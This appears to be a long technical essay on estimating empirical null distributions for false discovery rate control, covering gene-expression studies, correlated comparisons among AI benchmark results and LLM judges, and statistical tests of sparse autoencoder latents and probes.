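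Two of the five methods, cashr and locfdr, fit the null to the data. The other three use the theoretical null. They are the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure; qvalue, which is similar but estimates the null proportion instead of treating it as 1; and ashr, which has the same model of effects as cashr but assumes independent noise. Comparing ashr with cashr therefore shows how much the correlated-noise null itself helps.

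Most methods kept the average false discovery proportion at or below 0.10 in most settings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure did so in all 18 combinations. The method most likely to exceed 0.10 was ashr, but its average never rose above 0.20. On this evidence, a researcher who cares only about the long-run average has little reason to give up Benjamini–Hochberg.

In individual screens, however, the false discovery proportion for most methods was often far above or below 0.10. Sun and Stephens measured this by the root-mean-square distance of the proportion from 0.10, and cashr had the smallest distance in every combination. They also measured power, the share of real effects that a method found. In most settings, cashr found more than most other methods. Only ashr sometimes found more than cashr, and when it did, it also made many more false discoveries.

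Sun and Stephens took the screens with normally distributed effects and a null proportion of 0.9 and divided them into three equal groups by the width of their noise. In the middle group, all the methods gave similar and reasonable results. The table covers the other two.

| Method | Narrowest third (pseudo-deflation) | Widest third (pseudo-inflation) |
|---|---|---|
| cashr | False discoveries near 10%, good power | False discoveries near 10%, good power |
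| locfdr | Better power than the methods with the theoretical null | Very few false discoveries, but much lower power |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, qvalue, ashr | Far fewer false discoveries than 10%, lower power | Often far more false discoveries than 10% |

locfdr fails in the widest third for the reason given earlier: its normal curve predicts too many no-effect z-scores in the tails, where most of the detectable effects are. ashr goes wrong in the opposite way, by treating wide shoulders as a large number of modest effects. This lowers its estimate of the null proportion and makes every gene in the screen look more promising.

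No method did particularly well at a null proportion of 0.99. Only about 100 of the 10,000 genes then have real effects. If those effects are normally distributed, only about three are larger than 4.3, which is roughly the size at which a single effect stands out among 10,000 tests. cashr and Benjamini–Hochberg looked similar in these screens, although cashr's median false discovery proportion tended to be closer to 0.10.

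cashr also did well with skewed and two-peaked effects, which its model doesn't allow for. But Sun and Stephens designed both the method and the test, and they have no proof that cashr controls the FDR. They settled on the weights for its penalty after trying 25 combinations in simulations, although they report that the choice made little difference. They also assigned the effects to genes at random. A gene that responded strongly to some shared factor was therefore no more likely than any other to have a real effect. The simulation therefore can't reveal how often the ranking errors described in the previous section occur.

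Random grouping also rules out confounders. When a real study compares patients with healthy people, the two groups may differ in age, diet or the day a laboratory processed their samples. Drawing both groups at random from the same set of livers turns any such systematic difference into chance variation.

### Tests by other groups

Kim, Kim and Park (2026) independently test the idea behind cashr in *Empirical Null Estimation via Adaptive Shifting and Tail Reconstruction*. Their method, TRAIL, describes the null with the same series of normal derivatives but fits it differently. They assume the lower part of the histogram is mostly free of real effects, which is reasonable when real effects can only be positive, and use it to estimate the upper tail of the null.

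They point out a difficulty with the series that does not arise with a normal curve. A normal curve has only a mean and a standard deviation, so once the centre of the histogram fixes those two numbers, the tail is fixed too. The series is more flexible. Two versions of it can have nearly the same shape over the centre but put 95% of the null there in one case and 97% in the other, leaving 5% or 3% for the tail. The central z-scores hardly distinguish the two versions, so an excellent fit to the middle of a histogram is weak evidence that the p-values in the tail are right.

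TRAIL removes the upper z-scores, fits the series to the rest, and fills the gap with artificial z-scores drawn from the fitted null. It then refits the series and repeats the process. An earlier method by two of the same statisticians replaced all the artificial z-scores at every round, so an error near the cutoff could spread into the tail. TRAIL keeps the ones nearest the cutoff and redraws only those further out, moving outwards block by block. It also chooses the number of terms in the series, using a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra terms.

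In simulations with several kinds of dependence, Kim and colleagues found that TRAIL's false discoveries were generally more stable than those of other empirical-null methods, and its power was competitive. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, as the number of tests grows, TRAIL controls the FDR and finds as many real effects as a researcher who knew the true null would. cashr has no comparable theorem. The results support using normal derivatives as building blocks, but not cashr's fitting procedure, which uses the whole histogram and estimates the effects at the same time. These simulations, too, were run by the method's developers.

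Kim and colleagues also applied TRAIL to 48 studies of coronary artery disease, where it made more discoveries on average than competing empirical-null methods. This result is hard to interpret because the extra discoveries could be real effects or false ones. Efron made the same complaint about comparisons of methods on the breast cancer data, in which other statisticians had presumed that the better method makes more discoveries.

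Zheng and colleagues' method, eFDP, estimates the histogram of no-effect scores from split data. In most of their simulations, it kept the false discovery proportion closer to the target than existing methods did and had higher power. They also applied it to a large public set of breast cancer gene measurements, different from the one Efron used. There, eFDP kept the main discoveries of the more cautious methods and reported fewer genes than Benjamini–Hochberg, which Zheng and colleagues describe as too liberal. They may be right, but the real data can't confirm it because nobody knows which of the genes really differ.

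### Breast cancer and HIV

In the breast cancer study of seven BRCA1 patients and eight BRCA2 patients, the fitted normal null reduced the number of discoveries from 107 to none. Efron looked for an ordinary explanation of the wide histogram, such as the clearly skewed gene measurements, which might have distorted the z-scores.

To test whether skewness was the cause, Efron shuffled the 15 patients' labels many times and recalculated the z-scores each time. Shuffling breaks any link between genes and mutations but keeps the skewed measurements. The pooled z-scores followed the standard normal distribution almost exactly, so skewness wasn't the cause. Many researchers would have concluded from this result that they could use the theoretical null.

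Efron's 2007 article shows why that would be a mistake. The shuffled data had an average of 18.7 z-scores above 2.5, close to the 20 that the theoretical null predicts. But shuffling patients preserves the correlations between genes, so some shuffles gave wide histograms and others narrow ones. Shuffles with few z-scores near zero tended to have many above 2.5. The average over all shuffles describes a typical screen, but the real data had unusually few z-scores near zero. When Efron took this into account, the expected number of no-effect z-scores above 2.5 rose from 18.7 to about 118.

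The figure of 118 needs some caution because it corresponds to a dispersion variable A of about 0.98, more than six times the typical size for these genes. Correlation between genes would very rarely produce a value this large by chance, so the correlated microarrays described earlier are a more likely cause.

The fitted null produced no discoveries partly because of the shape of the fitted curve, so this result isn't evidence that all 107 genes discovered with the theoretical null are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff for those 107 genes was a p-value of 0.1 × 107/3,226, or 0.0033, which corresponds to a z-score of about ±2.94. The theoretical null predicts about 11 genes beyond that cutoff. The fitted normal null, with a standard deviation of 1.58, predicts about 200 if no gene has an effect, which is nearly twice as many as there were. The theoretical null therefore predicts far too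 few moderately large z-scores, while the fitted curve predicts too many in the tails. The study still gives no good reason to believe in all 107 genes.

In the HIV study, which compared four infected men with four uninfected men, the fitted null had the opposite effect and raised the number of discoveries from 22 to 180. The fitted null had a mean of −0.11 and a standard deviation of only 0.75, so a gene needed a z-score above about 2.2 or below −2.4 to count as a discovery, compared with beyond about ±3.6 under the theoretical null.

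That region contains 180 of the 7,680 genes. If no gene had an effect, about 180 should fall there under the theoretical null but only about 18 under the fitted null. The 180 genes could therefore all be false positives, or about nine-tenths of them could be real effects, depending on whether the null is as narrow as the centre of the histogram suggests.

The fitted null has better support here than in the breast cancer study. Efron estimated that α was about 0.42 for the HIV genes. A standard deviation of 0.75 requires A to be about −0.31, which is smaller in magnitude than is typical for A. Correlation between genes could easily have produced this value, even without the cancelling noise between microarrays described earlier. Efron found the narrow null quite believable. But a researcher who adopts it is relying on the central z-scores to justify discoveries at a z-score of 2.2, which few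 geneticists would have reported on the usual grounds.

### Leukaemia and mouse hearts

Sun and Stephens applied their five methods to two further studies. One compared 7,128 genes between two types of leukaemia in 72 patients. The other compared 17,191 genes between the left and right ventricles of embryonic mouse hearts, with only two samples from each side, but each sample pooled tissue from 150 mice. The table gives the number of discoveries at an FDR of 0.10.

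| Method | Leukaemia | Mouse hearts |
|---|---|---|
| cashr | 385 | 0 |
| locfdr | 282 | 0 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 1,579 | 4,130 |
| qvalue | 1,972 | 6,502 |
| ashr | 3,346 | 17,191 |

ashr reported every gene in the mouse study. It had no way to explain the wide histogram except by real effects, and once it had concluded that nearly all genes differ, even a z-score near zero counted as a discovery.

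Both histograms were much wider than the theoretical null and had wide shoulders, but their tails differed. The leukaemia histogram had long tails, which suggests that some genes really differ strongly between the two types. The mouse histogram had short tails, and correlation tends to produce this combination of wide shoulders and short tails. Results from the two fitted-null methods were broadly consistent with this, with hundreds of discoveries in the leukaemia study and none in the mouse study.

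They disagree about the null itself. In a later dissertation, Sun reports the normal curves that locfdr fitted. For the mouse data, the curve had a mean of 0.07, a standard deviation of 2.18 and a null proportion of 1.08. That proportion would mean that about 18,600 genes had no effect in a study of 17,191. As in the earlier factor example, the normal curve matched a broad, flat peak but had tails that the data didn't have.

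The size of the mismatch can be calculated from the number of Benjamini–Hochberg discoveries. The 4,130 genes on that list imply a cutoff of about ±2.26. The theoretical null predicts about 410 no-effect genes beyond this cutoff, while locfdr's curve predicts about 5,600. Because 5,600 is more than the 4,130 genes observed there, locfdr reports no discoveries.

cashr's null followed the mouse histogram much more closely, particularly in the tails, and gave a null proportion of 0.88. On this estimate 12% of the genes differ between the ventricles, but no single gene had a local false discovery rate below 0.80. Sun and Stephens consider two explanations. The study may have had too little power, or there may be no large differences to find. They favour the second, because 99% of the estimated effects were smaller than a 1.2-fold change in gene activity.

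The 12% estimate is less certain than the absence of large effects. Small effects and correlated noise can produce nearly the same histogram, so an estimate of how many genes differ slightly depends heavily on cashr's penalties.

Correlation alone also seems unlikely to explain the mouse data. About 24% of the genes lay beyond ±2.26, ten times as many as under the theoretical null. Even if a single factor accounted for half the variance of every z-score, which would be very strong correlation, its value u would have to be about ±2.5 to put that many no-effect genes so far out. This happens in little more than 1% of screens. Lasting differences in how the laboratory handled the left and right samples, or standard errors that were too small with only two samples per side, could more easily have widened the histogram. Neither satisfies cashr's assumption about the noise. Its result of no discoveries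 may well be right, but the fact that it fits the histogram doesn't establish that correlation widened it.

For the leukaemia data, locfdr fitted a null curve with a standard deviation of 1.58 and estimated a null proportion of 0.91. That proportion is possible, so the user would see no sign of a problem in the output. Sun and Stephens consider the curve too wide for correlation to have produced, and they think locfdr again exaggerated the tails. cashr estimated a null proportion of 0.81, and its null had a noticeably shorter right tail, especially between 4 and 5, so it reported 37% more genes than locfdr.

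Their objection holds only if correlation is what widened the null. If the two groups of patients also differed in age or in how their samples were handled, the true standard deviation of the no-effect z-scores could have been 1.58. At least 103 genes are on cashr's list but not on locfdr's, and many of them could then be false discoveries.

The choice between the theoretical null and either fitted null matters much more than the choice between cashr and locfdr. The 1,579 Benjamini–Hochberg discoveries have z-scores beyond about ±2.29. About 160 of them are expected to be false under the theoretical null, and about 970 under locfdr's null. Even if locfdr overestimates the tails, the true number of false discoveries is probably well above 160.

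### Known effects, real noise and replication

In a simulation, researchers know which discoveries are false, but the data contain only the kinds of noise they put in. Using real liver samples made the noise more realistic, but grouping them at random excluded the hidden differences that may have widened the breast cancer, leukaemia and mouse histograms. Data from a real study contain all of its noise, but a researcher who gets 1,579 discoveries from one method and 385 from another can't count the errors on either list. The simulations support the conclusion that cashr keeps individual screens closer to the target than the other four methods when each test is sound and only correlation distorts the histogram. Researchers often can't tell from the histogram alone whether a particular real screen meets these conditions.

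New samples could help settle which of the disputed genes really differ, but Sun and Stephens compare lists drawn from the same leukaemia and mouse data and don't follow up those genes in a second study. For the mouse hearts, genes already known to differ between the ventricles could provide a partial check, because a method that misses all of them is probably too cautious.

Repeating a study and comparing the two lists would be a poor test, however. In the prostate cancer study described earlier, Efron estimated that genes with real differences had an average local false discovery rate of 0.68, far above any sensible cutoff. Most real differences were therefore too weak to be reported. Efron expected a second study of the same size to produce another list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first, even though the theoretical null fitted the data well and most genes on both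 lists would have real differences.

Testing the disputed genes as a group would be more informative. If the theoretical null was right about the breast cancer study, about 96 of the 107 genes really differ, and nearly all of those should differ in the same direction in new patients. If none of the 107 really differs, only about half should match the original direction, by chance. The second study would need new patients and preferably a different laboratory, since any difference in how the original laboratory handled the two groups could recur along with any real effects. The number of matches would also vary more than if the genes were independent, because the genes would be correlated in the new samples too.

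## Correlation among AI benchmark comparisons

Researchers who compare AI models create much of the correlation among their comparisons when they choose the models, the questions and the grader, so they can often work out how strong it will be before they see any results. The correlations between genes came from biology and laboratory conditions, and statisticians had to estimate them from the data.

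### Many models and one reference

Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 models with one reference model on the same benchmark, and all 1,001 are equally good. Each measured accuracy is the true accuracy plus an error. The errors are independent and have the same standard error s. If e₀ is the reference model's error and eᵢ is the error of model i, then

zᵢ = (eᵢ − e₀) / (s√2).

The shared term e₀ contributes half of the variance of every z-score, so any two z-scores have a correlation of 0.5. The typical correlation in the breast cancer study was only about 0.15.

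All comparisons in a single screen share one value of e₀, so the histogram has a standard deviation of √0.5, or 0.71, around a centre that depends on e₀. If the reference model scored two standard errors too high by chance, the centre is −1.41. About 220 of the 1,000 models then have z-scores below −1.96 and look significantly worse than the reference, compared with 25 under the theoretical null. If e₀ is zero, only about six models look significantly different in either direction, compared with 50 under the theoretical null.

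The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q = 0.10 would usually report none of the 220 models, because the theoretical null predicts 50 z-scores beyond ±1.96 and 50/220 is well above 0.10. But if the reference was lucky by 2.5 standard errors, the procedure would report about 250 models, all false discoveries. Luck at least that extreme, good or bad, occurs in just over 1% of screens. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate below 0.10 because it reports nothing in nearly all screens, even though it reports hundreds of false discoveries in a few.

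A fitted normal null would have a mean of −1.41 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which is exactly right here because all loadings are equal. But subtracting that mean compares each model with the average of all 1,000 instead of the reference, so it would also remove any real difference between the reference and the rest.

Comparing every pair among 100 equally good models gives weaker correlation. Any two of the 4,950 comparisons have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 if they share a model and zero if they don't. About 4% of pairs of comparisons share a model, so the root-mean-square correlation α is about 0.10. The histogram's standard deviation depends entirely on how spread out the 100 models' errors happen to be, and it exceeds 1.12 in about 5% of screens. With ten models and 45 comparisons, it exceeds 1.37 equally often. Chance variation of this kind could explain part of the surplus and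 the shortage of significant results that Wang found between training runs with different random seeds.

### Shared questions and related models

Independent errors are unrealistic when all the models answer the same questions, which is why Miller recommends the paired standard error. Let dₖ be the difference between two models' scores on question k, which is 1, 0 or −1 for right-or-wrong scoring, and let d̄ be its average over n questions. The standard error of d̄ is

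√[Σ(dₖ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))].

If each model's question scores have variance v and the two models' scores have a correlation of ρ, this is approximately √[2v(1 − ρ)/n].

The correlation between two models' scores on a question, ρ, affects the null more directly than the other correlations that researchers measure on benchmarks. Because the questions are a sample from a larger pool, ρ is also the correlation between the sampling errors in the two models' accuracies. Wang found across more than 100,000 pairs of models that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is roughly v, the variance of one model's scores. If both models have variance v, then 2v(1 − ρ) ≈ v, so ρ is about 0.5. The standard errors that Mandujano Reyes reports for six small models imply a value of about 0.4.

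Shared difficulty doesn't change the correlation between comparisons if ρ is the same for every pair of models. Two comparisons with the same reference then each have a variance of 2v(1 − ρ)/n, and their covariance is v(1 − ρ)/n, so their correlation is still 0.5.

Model families make these correlations unequal. Suppose two models fine-tuned from the same base have a ρ of 0.8 with each other, while every other pair has 0.5. Their comparisons with an unrelated reference then have a correlation of 0.8. If the reference is instead related to only one of the two models compared with it, the correlation falls to about 0.32. The researcher usually knows which models are related, so the comparisons are not exchangeable.

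Part of the noise arises because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the sample of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the prediction noise, but the effect can be large. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between a typical pair of models has to be about 8 percentage points to be significant with one answer per question, but only 2 to 4 points with averaging.

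Averaging can also weaken the correlation that a shared reference creates. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. If a researcher averaged many answers from the reference model alone, the correlation between comparisons would fall from 0.5 to about 0.17 or less. This takes much less computation than repeating the evaluation for all 1,000 models.

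### Questions that come in clusters

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or repeat a question in several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all its questions wrong, so ten questions about it contain less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller's clustered standard error, which Mandujano Reyes also uses, allows for this by adding a term to the ordinary variance:

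clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here sᵢ is the model's score on question i, s̄ is its average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If the model's answers within a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the added term is positive. With m questions per cluster and a correlation of r between their scores, the variance increases by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r. For ten questions per passage and r = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, which makes the standard error 1.67 times as large.

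Mandujano Reyes found ratios of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 in three simulated settings, and Miller reported ratios of up to 3 on real benchmarks, all for the accuracy of a single model. When a researcher compares two models, the effect of a passage's difficulty cancels out only if the passage is equally hard for both. The researcher should therefore apply the clustered formula to the differences dₖ.

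Ignoring clusters widens the histogram in every screen, even if the tests are uncorrelated, as in the earlier example of film reviews in groups of five. If the true standard error is 1.67 times the calculated one, about 24% of no-effect z-scores fall beyond ±1.96. A normal empirical null could account for this if the ratio were the same for every comparison, but the researcher knows which questions belong together, so calculating the standard errors correctly is simpler.

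### Shared mistakes and shared graders

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did models with the same base architecture in the first dataset, the only one where the architecture was known. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different developers and architectures.

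This correlation of errors doesn't determine ρ. Suppose two models each get 30% of the questions wrong, independently of each other, and always choose the same wrong answer when both fail. Their agreement on errors is perfect, but their right-or-wrong scores have a correlation of zero.

Shared mistakes matter more when another language model grades the answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues used a judge model's own answers as the answer key for the other models. The judge gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, which raised the measured accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family.

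This kind of error is a confounder, since it would recur with new questions. If a judge raises the measured accuracy of models from its own family by 3 percentage points compared with other models, their z-scores shift by about 2 on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and by about 6.5 on one of 10,000. These figures use Wang's approximation for the paired variance and assume an accuracy of about 70%. A researcher might mistake the shift for a real advantage of that family.

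High agreement between the judge and human graders doesn't rule this out. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated ratings on a five-point scale and found that, for several common agreement measures, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. A likely reason is that a judge with little random noise produces small standard errors, so even a slight bias looks significant. Arawjo recommends having people grade a random sample of the answers and using the differences between their grades and the judge's to correct the estimates, standard errors and tests.

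### Correlated abilities

Most published correlation measurements concern whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, not errors or sampling noise. Researchers apply factor analysis to a table of models' scores to look for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between benchmarks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then predict the scores from an S-shaped curve. The predictions are fairly good, but some errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a general factor, with some remaining correlations that depended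 on task content.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found a dominant factor that partly tracked model size. This factor split into two of similar importance in a statistical model that included size and allowed for an S-shaped relation between ability and score. Kearns attributes this improvement to separating size from ability, but almost the same split appeared in a model that had the S-shaped relation and left out size.

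The number of factors also depends on the sample of models and the method. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained only 64% among models released since September 2024, but that sample had just four models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor, whereas *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight.

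Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, warn that question format contributes to these correlations. Models' rankings agreed more closely on benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, even when the subjects differed. They instead measured overlap using perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts text. For each benchmark, they looked for words in ordinary documents on which a model's perplexity predicted its score, then compared these sets of words across benchmarks.

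| Study | Models and tests | Correlation between abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Average of 0.73 |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 reasoning and language tasks | Average of 0.64, or 0.48 after allowing for model size |
| Krakauer | Up to 39 models, 8 benchmarks | Average of 0.82 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | One factor explains 75% of the variance |
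| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | One capability number gives an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores |
| Wu and colleagues | 32 models, 89 benchmarks | High throughout |

None of these figures measures the correlation between null z-scores in a comparison of two particular models. Stronger models tend to do better in both mathematics and law, so scores on the two benchmarks are correlated across models. But a sample of mathematics questions that happens to favour one model doesn't make a separate sample of law questions any more likely to favour it. The sampling errors are independent unless the benchmarks share questions or a grader.

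Some benchmarks share questions. BIG-Bench Hard, which Kearns used, takes random samples of up to 250 questions from tasks in an older collection. If a researcher tested the same two models on a task of 1,000 questions and on a random 250 of them, the two z-scores would have a correlation of √(250/1,000), or 0.5.

When the models themselves are the sample, correlations between their abilities also produce correlated noise in the z-scores. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one company's training approach produces generally better models, and compares 20 of its models with 20 from elsewhere on each of the 19 tasks that Kearns used. One group may contain stronger models by chance, which would shift the z-scores on all the tasks. If every pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.64, the no-effect histogram would have a standard deviation of only 0.6, and its centre would vary between samples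 of models with a standard deviation of 0.8. This design is very similar to a gene-expression study, with models in place of tissue samples and tasks in place of genes.

### How evaluators correct for many comparisons

Researchers who compare several models usually try to limit the chance of even one false claim. Holm's method, a common choice, sorts the m p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It is valid under any dependence between the tests and always rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni's correction.

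Chandrahas's evalci software package offers both Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The earlier reanalysis of nine models used Holm's method and found three non-significant gaps, of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. Only the overall accuracies were public, so Chandrahas generated artificial answers for each model independently and used an unpaired test, which gives z-scores of about 2.2 to 2.4 for these gaps. If the real answers had a ρ of 0.5, a paired test would raise the z-scores to between 3.1 and 3.4, and all three gaps would be significant even after correction for 36 comparisons.

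Pairing made less difference for the six models that Mandujano Reyes compared, where paired and unpaired tests gave the same number of significant pairs before correction. After correction, three pairs remained significant with paired tests, but only two of them did with a model that included random effects for subjects and questions. The third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

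In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, at least one false alarm occurred 19% of the time, compared with about 26% for six independent tests. Comparisons that share a model tend to produce false alarms together, so false alarms occur in fewer studies but in larger groups. Bonferroni's correction reduced the rate to 4%.

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, uses methods that take account of how comparisons are related. Shaffer's method uses the fact that some combinations of equal pairs are impossible. If four models are not all equal, at most three of the six pairs can still be equal, so after the first significant result the method can divide 0.05 by three instead of five. The Romano–Wolf method repeatedly resamples the questions and records how large the most extreme test statistic becomes by chance. It keeps all the models' answers to each question together, which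 preserves the correlation between comparisons and makes the correction less strict when many of them rise and fall together. Arawjo recommends it only with at least 30 questions because it is unstable in smaller samples.

In *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025) use Holm–Šidák, a variant of Holm's method, and describe it as valid under any dependence. Holm's original method is, but the variant requires independence or certain kinds of positive dependence. The error probably has little practical effect, because two-sided tests with jointly normal statistics meet this requirement. Ackerman et al. compared 15 code-writing systems across four programming languages and found that all 105 pairs differed significantly.

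### Would an empirical null suit benchmark results?

No published study seems to have fitted an empirical or correlated-noise null to benchmark statistics, although the literature is scattered and one would be easy to miss. The recent paper on unknown nulls by Tian and colleagues, for example, uses gene-expression data to illustrate the problem.

Empirical-null methods are poorly suited to leaderboards because most differences between the models are real. Suppose the true accuracies of 100 models have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the benchmark has 1,000 questions. The standard error of a difference is then about 1.5 points, and the z-scores for all pairs have a standard deviation of about 5. A gap of 12 points would be unremarkable under a normal curve fitted to the centre of their histogram, even though its z-score is about 8. In the extreme case of the 15 code-writing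 systems, Ackerman and colleagues found that every pair differed, so there are no null comparisons from which to estimate the null distribution.

The 4,950 pairwise comparisons among 100 models on a leaderboard depend on only 100 measured accuracies, so an estimate of the null from the histogram of comparisons is much less precise than one from 4,950 separate tests. Most published analyses compare far fewer than 100 models.

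Small benchmarks also make z-scores coarse. Wang notes that many leading tests of AI agents have fewer than 1,000 questions, and one has fewer than 100. If two models disagree on only 20 questions, z can take just 21 values, spaced about 0.45 apart. The histogram of such z-scores has gaps that neither a normal curve nor the smooth derivative series can reproduce.

Screens of individual questions or pieces of text test many more hypotheses. To find words that predict benchmark performance, Wu and colleagues used 32 models to measure how performance was associated with perplexity at about 8.45 billion positions in ordinary text. They kept roughly the 1% of positions with the strongest associations. The association statistics formed a sharp peak, which they took as support for their assumption that most positions carry no useful information. But a model that predicts one text well tends to predict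 others well, and a shared factor with similar loadings across positions also produces a sharp peak. If stronger models have lower perplexity almost everywhere, even positions at the centre of the peak may have real associations with performance.

A researcher could also test two models on each of the 12,032 questions in a large benchmark by asking both models each question many times. If the models are fixed, the random variation in their answers is independent across questions, so the tests are nearly uncorrelated and the theoretical null should work well.

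Conclusions about two training methods are harder to draw. Wang points out that training seeds, unlike prediction seeds, don't act independently on each question, and the seed of one training run can affect performance on thousands of questions at once. A screen comparing two methods on each question would have many hypotheses and the kind of correlated noise that cashr models. But with one training run per method, the histogram can't show whether a difference on many questions came from the method or the seed.

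## Statistical tests of sparse autoencoder features and probes

A screen of latents resembles a gene-expression study more closely than a leaderboard does, because it tests thousands of features on the same samples. Researchers usually test each feature separately and then correct for the number of tests. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), for example, compared the activations of 98,304 neurons on original prose and AI-generated text, using a t-test for each neuron and a Bonferroni threshold of about 10⁻⁸ (a z-score of about 5.7). Correlation between neurons would rarely push a no-effect z-score that far, since it mostly widens the shoulders of the z-score histogram. But the threshold is accurate only if each statistic follows its theoretical null very far into the tail, and the statistics of sparse latents often don't.

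### Why the z-scores of latents are correlated

In the sentiment screen, chance imbalances in topic or vocabulary can act as shared factors, just as length does. Latents also overlap, because an autoencoder may split one concept among several of them. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, compared emails people wrote with and without access to ChatGPT, and three latents tracked the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". If chance had put more of these emails in one group, all three z-scores would have risen together.

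Guo and colleagues estimated how much latents overlap in four language models. They used the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one latent's variation that the other latents can predict. The factor was above 10 for at least 96% of the latents they had selected in each model, and its median was between 78 and 142, which means an R² of about 0.99. (They measured the model's activation along each latent's direction, which varies more smoothly than the latent's own activation.)

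Hundreds of weak correlations can add up to an R² of 0.99, so a value that high doesn't mean that any two latents are strongly correlated. The R² therefore doesn't determine the root-mean-square correlation α, which controls how far the histogram can widen. Researchers could calculate α directly from the correlations between latents across texts of the same class.

Common causes such as length also affect probes. Guo and colleagues used simple probes that predict a model's output from its activation along one latent's direction. When they pooled all the prompts for a task, differences between prompt groups with different answers or lengths typically accounted for 63 to 82% of a probe's coefficient, depending on the model. They therefore fitted probes only within groups of prompts with the same answer and length.

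Probes that share test prompts have correlated z-scores too. If two probes have learned nothing about a yes-or-no property but give the same prediction on 90% of the test prompts, their z-scores have a correlation of 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. Probes on neighbouring layers may well agree this often, since each layer usually changes the activations only a little.

### Latents that are rarely active

Over repeated screens, correlation leaves each z-score normally distributed, but sparsity makes it non-normal. A latent that is never active in the sample has no z-score, because its difference and standard error are both zero. If a latent is active on only one of the 1,000 reviews, its z-score is exactly 1 or −1 however strong the activation is, because that one activation determines both the difference and its standard error. If it is active on five reviews with equal strength, its z-score can take only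 six values, the largest about 2.25. Such a latent reaches ±2.25 in about 6% of screens when it has no effect, compared with 2.5% under the theoretical null.

Thousands of latents with z-scores of exactly 1 or −1 would flatten the top of the histogram, so a normal curve fitted to the centre would be too wide even without correlation or real effects. The researcher knows how often each latent is active, so they could fit separate nulls for rare and common latents, as with the loadings discussed earlier.

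The errors can be much larger when the classes differ in size. Suppose 20 prompts mention a living room, 980 don't, and a latent is active on a random 2% of all prompts. The latent has about a two-thirds chance of being inactive on all 20 living-room prompts, which makes its estimated variance in that class zero. If the standard error uses a separate variance for each class, as in Welch's t-test, the z-score is then about −4.5 without any real effect. With a single variance for both classes, it would be about −0.6.

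Other discovery scores can favour rare latents. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines a score that divides a token's frequency when a latent is active by the token's overall frequency. If the latent is active on every occurrence of a rare token, the score equals the total number of tokens divided by the number of times the latent was active. The score is then highest for the latents that are active least often, no matter how many occurrences of the token support the association.

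Rounding can also make a z-score meaningless. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), a measure of similarity between repeated training runs took only three values across 15 pairs, because the figures were recorded to four decimal places. The paper reports a z-score only if the no-effect values vary by more than the rounding.

### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar instead used Model-X knockoffs to handle correlated latents. This method generates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each latent. Swapping any set of latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged, so a copy has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does. The method generates the copies without using the sentiment labels, so they carry no information about sentiment beyond what the real latents contain.

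The next step is to fit one model that predicts sentiment from the latents and their copies together. If βⱼ is the coefficient of latent j and β̃ⱼ that of its copy, the test statistic is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|.

If latent j adds nothing to the prediction, Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The threshold t therefore follows the same counting rule as SENS, the method for symmetric nulls described earlier. It is the smallest value at which one plus the number of statistics at or below −t is at most q times the number at or above t. The researcher reports every latent with Wⱼ ≥ t.

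With exact copies, knockoffs keep the FDR at or below q however strongly the latents are correlated. A chance imbalance in review length affects a latent with no effect and its copy alike, so it doesn't favour the latent over its copy.

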